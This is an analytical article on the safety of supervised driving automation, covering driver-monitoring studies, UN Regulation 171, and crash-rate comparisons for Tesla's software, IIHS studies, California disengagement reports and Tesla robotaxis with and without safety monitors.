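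The large number of anticipated problems doesn't help to measure *q* either. When a driver takes over before a confusing junction, nobody learns whether Autopilot would have failed there or whether the driver would have caught the failure. The prompt responses, of which there were about 390, are more informative, but they include only problems to which drivers did respond. Had they been a random sample of sudden faults, the absence of misses would have put *q* below about 0.8%.

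The choice of drivers may also have made the result look better than it should. Edward Niedermeyer pointed out in *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* (The Drive) that the MIT team checked the driving records of people who borrowed its cars and gave them more training than a normal buyer gets. The team recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where he expected to find fans and shareholders who would want to make Autopilot look good. Niedermeyer acknowledged that he thought Fridman was biased towards Tesla, but his points about sampling don't depend on that.

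Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have kept drivers alert. If so, their result fits Koopman's expectation that supervisors do better when faults are fairly common, and it is a poor guide to later software with fewer faults.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Reagan's team coded all highway driving, most of it uneventful, while Fridman's looked only at difficult moments that ended with the driver in control. The same person could eat on an empty highway and put both hands on the wheel before roadworks. Dividing attention this way would be reasonable if every problem were visible in advance, but it doesn't protect against a fault on the empty highway.

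Studies that last a month can also miss habits that take years to form. Niedermeyer quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. Experienced users probably drive most of the miles, so this alone doesn't show that they are at greater risk. The American football coach Kyle Shanahan had used Tesla's software for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. He said he had bent down to pick up his phone because he wrongly believed the software was on. A count of only the crashes that happen with the automation on would leave out an accident like this, even though reliance on the automation contributed to it.

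### Steering-wheel sensors and escalating alerts

The cheapest way to monitor a driver is to detect slight movements of the steering wheel under their hands. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to this kind of monitoring over a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. If the sensor detected no force on the wheel, the screen showed a small icon, a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

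In 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the silent first stage. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% | −37 points |

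Drivers learned to avoid the loud alerts and the lockout without keeping their hands on the wheel. They learned how long they could go without touching it, waited for the blue light, and then nudged the wheel. By the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent looking down or over their shoulder.

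IIHS summarised this as drivers learning to satisfy the reminders while continuing to do something else. In 126 cases they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands, and in 554 they turned a dial on the wheel, which the system also accepted.

The sensor could register a knee as a hand and might not detect a hand resting on the wheel. In about half of the alerts, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert but only 56% of the time during it, because they looked at the screen to read the message.

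Escalation probably still does some good. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and a driver who responds after three seconds is safer than one who responds after twenty. But the first stage could last 15 seconds without a sound, long enough for a car at 65 miles an hour to travel more than a quarter of a mile. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the alerts sooner and escalating them faster, but they didn't test this. They also had no comparison group without alerts and didn't code whole trips, so they couldn't measure whether the reminders made drivers more attentive overall.

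### Cameras and hands-free driving

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, which a driver can trick with a knee. Cadillac's Super Cruise uses such a camera to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and Tesla added camera monitoring to Autopilot in 2021, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. CBT News reported that about 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users in the IIHS survey said the system had locked them out at some point. Many drivers therefore let their attention lapse long enough to be locked out, even when a camera might be monitoring them, though people's memories of lockouts are less reliable than recordings.

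Driver-monitoring cameras vary in what they can detect. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* covers 14 systems, none of which met all of the institute's driver-monitoring requirements. Ford's systems immediately alerted the driver when testers covered the driver's face or the lens, but didn't detect when the driver's hands were busy with another task. BMW's didn't react to a covered face or lens, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver-monitoring camera. The tests measure what a system can detect and how it responds, so a carmaker could pass them without showing that its customers' behaviour had changed.

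Field research on hands-free driving also suggests that drivers can be attentive and still confused. In *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 drivers at moments when the automation switched itself off. The journal version (2023) reports that drivers then looked at the road in shorter glances and kept switching between it and the instrument display. They were probably trying to work out what had happened. In terms of the four stages, they had noticed the change but were still trying to understand it when they already had to steer the car. A clearer display could help them understand the change in a way that a stricter eye-tracking camera could not.

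### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, including those in the European Union, have had a standard for Level 2 systems since September 2024. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), calls them driver control assistance systems. The system must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the driving task. If the driver appears disengaged, it must give escalating warnings, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it must try to stop the car safely. Manufacturers must also monitor how their systems perform on the road.

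A car that met these rules would close some of the loopholes that drivers in the Tesla study found, since a driver could no longer look at a phone and satisfy the car by nudging the wheel. But the regulation governs signs of attention and sets no maximum for *q*, so a driver who stares at a stationary lorry and expects the car to brake would pass both checks.

Under proposals from April 2026, systems would no longer have to ask drivers to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. A related proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would strengthen monitoring of disengaged drivers. If both changes take effect, safety on those roads will depend more on eye tracking. That may be worthwhile, since holding the wheel is weak evidence of attention, but drivers with their hands in their laps also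 need longer to steer.

### Letting the driver steer along

Carmakers can also give drivers more to do. Some Level 2 systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, while others stop steering and may need the driver to switch them on again. An IIHS survey of 1,260 regular users compared Ford and Nissan systems, which allow this shared steering, with General Motors and Tesla systems, which don't. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel.

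In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), participants watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. When the road was clear, owners with shared steering and owners without it gave similar answers about whether they would keep their hands on the wheel. When the video showed them passing a pickup whose trailer touched the lane line, owners with shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would drive hands-free than owners without it. They were 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving.

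Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, thinks drivers may hesitate to intervene if they then have to turn the system back on. If so, shared steering would reduce *q* at the deciding stage, which reminders about hands and eyes don't address. The evidence is only what people said they would do, and they said it while watching a video that had already shown them the danger. Owners of different brands may also differ in temperament. A stronger test would give all the drivers the same car, with shared steering enabled for some and disabled for others.

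### Planted faults

None of these measures makes supervisors encounter faults more often. Airport security staff have the same problem, because they search thousands of bags for weapons that almost never appear. Many X-ray machines therefore occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners who press a button to report the weapon are then told it was a test, and those who miss it are told afterwards that they did.

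Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a related idea in the laboratory in 2007, after finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Several attempts to make people less strict about reporting targets failed. The researchers succeeded by interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got full feedback. People then continued to report targets more readily when targets were rare again. Their threshold for reporting a target had dropped, so they would also have raised more false alarms.

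Planted faults could do the same for supervisors of machines. If a car has one fault every 250 hours, one harmless test an hour would give its driver 250 practice faults for each real one. The tests would also measure *q* during normal use, which the camera studies can't do. If supervisors missed 10 of 200 tests, their estimated miss probability for that kind of fault would be about 5%, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 9%.

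Realistic tests are hard to run safely in cars. A screener can hold a bag until the gun is revealed to be fake, but a car can't safely simulate a swerve towards a barrier. It could show a false symbol on its screen, but that would train drivers to watch the screen, and they might learn to recognise the tests as quickly as Tesla's drivers learned the timing of the blue light. The method suits supervisors who see the machine's surroundings only through a display, such as drone operators, because software can add a false vehicle or freeze an altitude reading without affecting the aircraft. Those operators would still have to treat every anomaly as real until told otherwise, because they could miss a real fault if they assumed it was a test.

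## Crash rates of cars that the driver must supervise

Cameras inside cars show how drivers behave, but they record too few crashes to establish whether supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Comparing the crash rates requires records from very large fleets, and every available source lacks something needed to calculate *f*.

### Where the crash counts come from

| Source | What it covers | What it omits |
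|---|---|---|
| Police reports | Crashes the police recorded, with the place and type | Miles driven, minor crashes, usually whether the automation was on |
| Insurance claims | Claims for damage, and how long each car was insured | Type of road, whether the automation was on |
| Manufacturers' telemetry (data the cars transmit) | Crashes the sensors detect, and miles with the automation on | Crashes that cut off the data, most details of injuries and deaths |
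| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Crashes with the automation on at some point in the last 30 seconds | Miles driven, number of cars, near misses |

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires carmakers to report crashes that involve Level 2 systems. It is the main public source on crashes in which the automation was running. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports that Tesla's monthly total of reported crashes rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July, the highest so far. Because the order collects no mileage data, these totals can't show whether driving became more dangerous or Tesla's customers used the software more.

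In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage, road types and operating conditions (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They quote NHTSA's warning that nobody has "normalized or adjusted" the reports "by any measure of exposure". NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, and a raw count can be enough for that purpose.

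Tesla also withholds details that would help outsiders interpret its reports. For each of the four fatal crashes it reported for July, it redacted the description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. According to the senators, no other company regularly redacts its reports this way.

### The IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars

A researcher who doesn't know when the automation was on can still compare cars that have it with similar cars that don't. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) did this for model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis. The manufacturers told IIHS which features each car had. Cicchino matched the cars to police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and estimated their mileage from odometer readings and days insured. Her statistical model adjusted for the state, the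 model and model year, and the driver's age and gender.

She counted only crashes that steering and speed control might prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the vehicle in front, and lane-departure crashes in which a car ran off the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way. She excluded lane departures in which a driver was changing lanes, merging or turning. Her main analysis covered limited-access roads, such as interstates, where drivers use these systems most.

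The cars with partial automation also had emergency features that act only when a crash is close. On limited-access roads, Rogues with automatic emergency braking but no partial automation had about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as Rogues without it. Cicchino therefore compared cars that had partial automation and the emergency features with cars that had only the emergency features, so as not to credit the automation with the benefit of those features. A ratio of 0.74 in the table means that the cars with partial automation had 26% fewer crashes per mile.

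| Crashes | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less | Limited-access roads in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) | Not analysed |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) | 0.57 (0.35 to 0.94) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

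Cicchino left out BMW's rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking, so she couldn't separate the two effects.

In the first column, Rogues with Nissan's system, ProPILOT Assist, had about a quarter fewer of these crashes, but the system may not explain all of the difference. The equipped Rogues did even better on slow roads, where drivers seldom turn the system on and where it can't keep the car centred below 37 mph unless it is following another vehicle. Since a system that is off can't prevent a crash, the cars or their owners probably differed in some other way.

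Headlights are one possible explanation, since the advantage in lane departures was greatest in the dark. IIHS (2024) found from Nissan's marketing materials that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. Better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. The difference in the table is larger, at 43%, but its interval runs from 6% to 65%. Careful drivers may also be more likely to buy optional equipment.

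Dividing the ratio for limited-access roads by the ratio for slow roads removes any advantage that the equipped cars had on both. The result is 1.30 for rear-end crashes and 1.09 for lane departures, which would mean more crashes with the automation. The intervals are wide, roughly 0.8 to 2.0 and 0.7 to 1.7, because the equipped Rogues had only 54 to 73 crashes in each category. They are consistent with a moderate benefit, no effect or a good deal of harm.

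This check is limited because Cicchino had each car's total mileage but not its mileage on each type of road. If people who buy ProPILOT Assist do more of their driving on highways, her figures understate the system's benefit there and overstate it on slow roads. The check therefore removes the evidence for a benefit but does not prove that there is none.

The study also measures the effect of owning the system, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for an average of 8% to 20% of their limited-access miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used their system for 20% of those miles, even perfect automation could prevent only about 20% of the crashes, so a 26% reduction is hard to believe. Low use could also hide an increase in crashes. If a system doubled the crash rate while it was on, and drivers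 used it for 15% of their miles, the car's total would rise by 15%, which is within the interval for BMW.

Insurance claims for the same cars show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which is affiliated with IIHS, has data from insurers that cover 85% of privately owned passenger vehicles in the United States. Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and BMWs with these features had 13% fewer. Neither make had a statistically significant further reduction with partial automation. This evidence is weaker than Cicchino's because claims include so many low-speed bumps that a benefit on highways would be hard to detect.

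IIHS concludes that partial automation is a convenience feature, like heated seats. That is a fair summary of these studies, but the cars studied were early designs that mainly keep to a lane and follow traffic. Tesla's current software drives on city streets and makes turns, so it could prevent or cause other kinds of crashes.

### Tesla's own figures

Tesla knows when its software is on, so it can calculate the rate that Cicchino couldn't calculate. Tesla defines a major collision as one that deploys an airbag or another single-use restraint. It attributes the collision to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), regardless of who was to blame, if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

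Tesla claimed around 5 million miles per major collision in North America when it first published detailed figures in November 2025, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025). *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada) gives the updated figures from February 2026, which were 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. That is 0.19 major collisions per million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.20, so chance is no longer the main source of uncertainty.

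Tesla's best-known claim compares this rate with an estimate for all US vehicles. Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions in early 2026 and nine times fewer by November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from the newsletter Motorhead.

Tesla's page supporting its application for approval in Europe has a more informative comparison. It covers North America from January to October 2025 and only cars with the Hardware 4 computer, which partly explains why its mileage differs from Teslarati's. The comparison group is manually driven Teslas with features such as emergency braking.

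| Road | Major collisions, software on | Miles, software on (millions) | Rate per million miles, software on | Rate, driven by hand | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 1,206 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Arterial roads | 29 | 201 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector roads | 162 | 423 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Local streets | 49 | 82 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 382 | 1,912 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.5 |

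The last row makes the software look safer than it is, because drivers used it mostly on highways, which made up 63% of its miles but only 46% of the miles driven by hand. Over the same distance and mix of roads, people driving by hand would have had about 750 major collisions, compared with 382 for the software and its supervisors. The adjusted ratio is 2.0, with an interval of about 1.8 to 2.2.

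Tesla says on its safety page that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct and valid one, because all the cars report crashes in the same way. That is right, but drivers choose when to use the software, and Tesla concedes that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was.

These choices can matter a great deal. Suppose the software and its supervisor are exactly as safe as a person driving by hand, with 0.5 major collisions per million easy miles and 3 per million hard ones. If a fifth of the miles driven by hand are hard, the rate by hand is 1.0. If drivers switch the software off whenever things look difficult, so that only 4% of its miles are hard, its rate is 0.6. Those are the two rates Tesla reports for local streets, and in this example the software prevents nothing. (Switching it off before a difficult junction is sensible, but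 it moves the crashes that happen there into the other column.)

### Four criticisms of Tesla's comparison

Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and 10 called the result misleading marketing. The senators' letter repeated the main criticisms. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, though its website addresses some of these criticisms.

The example below starts with 0.20 airbag crashes per million miles for a supervised fleet and 1.40 for the national average, a ratio of seven. The size of the first correction comes from Reuters. The other sizes are invented to show how each correction works.

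| Correction, added to those above | Supervised fleet | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.40 | 7.0 |
| Count only airbag crashes in both groups | 0.20 | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| Compare with newer cars, which crash 25% less | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Use a 30-second window, which adds 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Include crashes that sent no data, which adds 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 1.5 |

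Tesla counts its own crashes only if a restraint, such as an airbag, deployed. But for the national average, it counts every vehicle in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many of those vehicles never deployed an airbag. For Reuters, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, recalculated an earlier Tesla claim of ten times fewer crashes. When he compared only airbag crashes, the ratio was about three.

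Tesla says it chose the tow-away sample because one of the other federal sources consists mostly of crashes with only property damage and the other covers only fatal crashes. It also says it adjusted the data as little as possible. Neither reason explains why Tesla didn't use airbag deployments, which the sample also records. Tesla points out that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes the national rate look too low and Tesla's cars look worse by comparison. This effect is probably smaller for crashes that need a tow truck.

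Tesla's separate national averages for highways and other roads are even less reliable. The federal data aren't broken down the same way, so Tesla split the national figure using the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars.

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old and often lacks emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Comparing their crash rates therefore attributes the benefits of a newer car to the software. To address this, Tesla publishes separate rates for its cars with and without these features, and it presents the early models without them as the best stand-in for the average vehicle.

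Those early models had 189 major collisions in 161 million miles, or one every 850,000 miles. If Benedetti's correction also applies to the later claim of seven times, the average US vehicle goes roughly 2 million miles between airbag crashes (5 million divided by 7, times 3). The early Teslas would then crash much more often than average, so comparing the software with them would make it look better. Newer Teslas driven by hand also go about 2 million miles between crashes, so they remain the better baseline.

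NHTSA's order covers crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after the software was last in use, but Tesla counts only those within five seconds. If a driver switches the software off and crashes ten seconds later, the order covers the crash but Tesla counts it as manual driving. Tesla says that five seconds allows for the time people need to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman (2025) replies in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that drivers can take much longer to respond to an unexpected danger.

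A window longer than five seconds would count some crashes under the software instead of under hand-driven cars, raising the software's crash rate and lowering the other. Using Tesla's 2025 figures, adjusted for road type, about 350 crashes would have to move to make the two rates equal. That is under 3% of the crashes in hand-driven cars, but nearly as many as the 382 that Tesla attributed to the software. It seems unlikely that so many dangers began with the software on and led to a crash between five and 30 seconds after it was off, though only Tesla has the data to check. Some crashes within 30 seconds are also unrelated to the software. NHTSA has good reason to use a long window because it is looking for defects, but the best window for estimating *f* may be between five and 30 seconds.

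Telemetry can be missing because a crash destroyed the equipment that would have sent it, or happened where there was no mobile signal. The senators note that Tesla's safety report acknowledges both problems. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data.

Missing crashes matter less when Teslas are compared with other Teslas. If 5% of crashes are missing from both groups, the ratio between their crash rates stays the same. Missing crashes bias comparisons with police records, and they affect death counts most, because the most violent crashes are the most likely to cut off the data. Tesla publishes no death rate for the software.

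Koopman is right that Tesla's figures don't show whether turning the software on makes a driver safer, because selection of easy miles could plausibly account for most or all of the apparent benefit, as in the example above. But the comparison within Tesla's fleet starts at a ratio of 2.0 in the software's favour, so for the software to be twice as dangerous as driving by hand, the combined errors would have to amount to a factor of four, which seems unlikely. Koopman therefore goes a little too far in thinking that nobody can conclude anything useful from Tesla's report.

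### Airbag crashes and city miles in 2026

Motorhead counted 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments in NHTSA's reports for January to September 2026. Of these, 536 were on highways, 160% more than a year earlier, and 414 were on other roads, 186% more. The total for the same months of 2025 was therefore about 350. Motorhead concludes that crashes are increasing faster than miles driven.

NHTSA's data can confirm only the first half of that conclusion, because they do not include mileage. The monthly crash totals that Lambert took from the same reports also rose during 2026. If owners kept driving 20 million miles a day, as they did early in the year, they covered about 5.5 billion miles in nine months and had 0.17 airbag crashes per million miles. At 30 million miles a day, the rate would be 0.12. Both rates are below the 0.19 that Tesla reported in February, even though NHTSA's reports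 also include Autopilot crashes and use the longer window.

The 2025 figure is harder to reconcile with Tesla's own count. NHTSA's reports contain about 350 crashes in nine months, a rate of fewer than 500 a year. Tesla counted 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles, about the distance its customers drove on the software in 2025. Tesla's count includes crashes in Canada and crashes that triggered restraints other than airbags, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. Koopman noted in late 2025 that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's crash reporting. If the 2025 reports were incomplete, some of the increase in 2026 may come from better reporting.

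More city driving explains little of the increase. Motorhead found that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's report of November 2025 to 42% in its October 2026 report. At Tesla's 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%. The shift also means that miles off highways grew about 29% more than highway miles, while airbag crashes off highways grew only 10% more than those on highways. So if the crash rate did rise, it rose more on highways.

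Tesla's earlier figures show that, with the software on, major collisions off highways fell from 0.58 to 0.34 per million miles between 2024 and 2025. On highways the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.12, which could be due to chance. At least for this stage of the software, the fall in cities counts against the stronger version of Koopman's argument about road testing, that the driver and machine together can become more dangerous as the machine improves. But this is only one comparison, and the drivers and the roads they chose also changed as the fleet's mileage more than quadrupled.

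Recent European collision counts are too small to show a trend. EVwire reports that Tesla's claimed advantage over hand-driven cars fell from 5.2 times in July 2026 to 4.1 times in September, as the total distance driven grew from 65 million to 102 million kilometres. Benzinga (2026) reports that the September figure is based on 12 collisions, three on highways and nine elsewhere. The 95% interval for a count of 12 is 6 to 21, so the advantage could be anywhere from 2.3 to 7.9 times, even if the rate for hand-driven cars were known exactly.

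### The range of *f*, and why it doesn't reveal *a* or *q*

For Tesla's supervised software in North America, a reasonable range for *f*, measured in airbag crashes, is 0.1 to 0.3 per million miles, or one every 3 to 10 million miles. The lower end uses NHTSA's count with a generous estimate of mileage. The upper end is Tesla's rate increased by half to account for crashes that its method may miss. The type of road makes a larger difference than this uncertainty, since Tesla's rate on local streets is five times its rate on highways. Based on these data, cars using the software could have anywhere from half as many airbag crashes as the same cars driven by hand to about the same number, or somewhat more if drivers use the software mainly for easy miles.

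The range for deaths is much wider. Lambert links seven deaths to the four fatal crashes in July 2026. At 20 million miles a day, that is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the national rate. But July was an unusually bad month, and the estimate leaves out Autopilot's miles, so it is probably too high. Because it is based on only four crashes, the long-run rate could be anywhere from a quarter of this estimate to two and a half times as high.

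None of these figures shows how often the software makes a dangerous mistake. Tesla counts crashes regardless of blame, so the total includes crashes in which another driver hit a Tesla waiting at a red light. Suppose that other drivers cause half of the 0.2 crashes per million miles, and that supervisors cause none. The remaining 0.1 could come from any of these combinations.

| Machine faults per million miles (*a*) | Miss probability (*q*) | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash with nobody supervising |
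|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 10,000,000 |

In the first row, excellent drivers supervise a car that is too dangerous to drive unsupervised. In the last row, the drivers prevent no crashes. Both cases would produce the same crash record. If supervisors also cause some crashes by intervening needlessly, even more combinations of car and driver performance would fit that record.

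Former Tesla employees told Reuters about videos in which drivers took over at the last second because the software hadn't recognised pedestrians in a crosswalk. This is some reason to rule out the last row, because it means drivers are correcting some dangerous faults, but a few clips can't show how many. Tesla tracks the miles between interventions, and the employees said two large screens in its Utah office displayed this number. One employee said the figure went up and down without consistent improvement.

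Publishing that figure would help, but it includes needless interventions, so it wouldn't be enough to separate *a* from *q*.

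## Robotaxis and test cars with and without a safety monitor

Robotaxi fleets make it possible to estimate *a* and *q* separately, because companies run much the same vehicle with and without a safety monitor on board. The crash rate with a monitor measures *f*, and the rate without one approximates *a*. If a car crashed ten times per million miles without a monitor and twice with one, *q* would be 20%, ignoring any crashes the monitor caused.

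In real fleets, the monitor's effect is harder to isolate. Companies remove the monitor when and where they think the car is ready, so miles driven with and without one also differ in software, roads and weather.

### California's disengagement reports

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report accidents and, once a year, disengagements. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2016, when every test car had a driver ready to take over. The totals below come from its data.

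| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Accidents | Miles per disengagement | Miles per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google) | 1,060,200 | 464 | 25 | 2,285 | 42,400 |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 14 | 35 | 715 |
| All others | 46,390 | 4,580 | 3 | 10 | 15,500 |
| Total | 1,116,605 | 5,328 | 42 | 210 | 26,600 |

(Banerjee and colleagues give 262 miles per disengagement, because they averaged across cars and manufacturers instead of dividing the totals.)

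They also concluded that human drivers were 15 to 4,000 times less likely to have an accident over the same distance. The upper figure is for GM Cruise, and the method inflated it. They estimated each company's accident rate by dividing its median car's disengagement rate by the company's disengagements per accident. GM Cruise's totals give one accident per 715 miles, about 700 times the human rate they used of one per 500,000 miles. Waymo's totals give a rate about 12 times the human one. Even these ratios are too high, because the human figure leaves out unreported minor bumps, while companies have to report any collision involving a test car. In more than 80% of the test-car accidents, the vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph.

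There was one accident for every 127 disengagements, but this ratio doesn't measure *q*, because many disengagements were precautions and nobody knows how many would have ended in a crash. In about half, the car itself handed over control, so the driver didn't have to notice the fault. Many of the accidents also didn't involve a fault that the driver missed. In one, a Waymo car decided to yield to a pedestrian but didn't stop, so the test driver took over and braked, and a car changing lanes behind it hit the Waymo. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the accident to the software's slow decision. An analyst could also count it under *h*, because the collision followed the driver's braking.

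Some companies reported how long drivers took to assume control after an alert. The average was 0.85 seconds, less than a third of the average in the laboratory takeover studies. These drivers had training and were paid to watch, and the figure again leaves out the time needed to notice a silent fault. It also hides a long tail. (Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours, presumably by mistake.)

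Reaction times grew as the miles accumulated and the cars improved, which fits Koopman's weaker claim that people supervise less well as faults become rarer. But the correlation between miles and reaction time was only 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, so miles account for less than 4% of the variation in either company's reaction times. A change in the kind of fault could also have made reactions slower.

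### Why disengagement counts are easy to game

Companies had to report disengagements that involved a technology failure or the car's safe operation. Banerjee and colleagues point out that companies could interpret both terms differently, and that the state could do little to check. A company could therefore lower its count by deciding that its drivers had taken over for comfort rather than safety. It could also lower the count by testing on empty suburban roads, where less can go wrong.

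A more dangerous way to lower the takeover count is to tell test drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in 10,000 miles, and ten of those interventions prevent a crash. If the new instruction cuts takeovers to 50 over the same distance, the cars will appear twice as good. But if drivers now react too late to prevent one of those ten crashes, testing has become more dangerous.

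Companies can also avoid the reports by calling the car a driver-assistance system. Tesla has logged only 562 test miles in California since 2016, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*. Its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area had passed a million miles by October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of a Tesla earnings call. Those rides use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with a driver at the wheel, so they count as Level 2 driver assistance.

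Counting crashes is harder to game, although Tesla's robotaxi crashes show that the comparison still depends on knowing the miles.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car, usually in the passenger seat. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles by November. By mid-January 2026 there had been 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles.

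Motorhead reports that Tesla began removing the safety monitors on January 22, 2026. It counts 19 crashes with monitors since July 2025 and 24 without them, with the unmonitored cars driving nearly 2 million miles through September 2026. Other counts of the same federal reports are consistent with these totals. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) covers 17 reports, Electrek counted 22 by July, and *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) puts the total above 40.

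The division between the two groups is less certain. Loynds writes that four of the eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, happened with a human supervisor in the car. Adding those four to the 17 crashes through March would give at least 21 with somebody on board. Motorhead may have left out engineering tests, or some of the four may have happened after September.

### How far the monitored cars drove

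Tesla hasn't published how many miles its robotaxis drove with monitors over the period of the 19 crashes. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) charts cumulative paid robotaxi miles, which EVwire reads as about 2.4 million through June. Tesla's July figure for miles driven without supervision was 380,000. If the rest were all driven in monitored robotaxis, those cars covered about 2 million miles.

But the chart may include the Bay Area cars, whose crashes Tesla reports separately because they are Level 2. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* at first assumed that it did, but dropped the assumption because Tesla said the Bay Area service had passed a million miles by October 2025, more than the whole chart showed at the time. But Electrek treated the Bay Area as part of the paid total in September 2026. If the chart does include those cars, the monitored robotaxis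 drove much less than 2 million miles, and the estimate of 800,000 by mid-January is also too high.

The table applies the Poisson intervals described earlier to the main possibilities.

| Cars | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 (9.6 to 29) |
| With monitors, if the chart leaves out the Bay Area | 19 | About 2 million | 9.5 (5.7 to 15) |
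| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | About 2 million | 12 (7.7 to 18) |

Cars with monitors crashed about 1.5 times as often as cars without them by the first estimate, and about 20% less often by the second. Both differences could be due to chance. The uncertainty about mileage is also large enough to reverse the comparison, and the intervals don't include it because they cover only chance.

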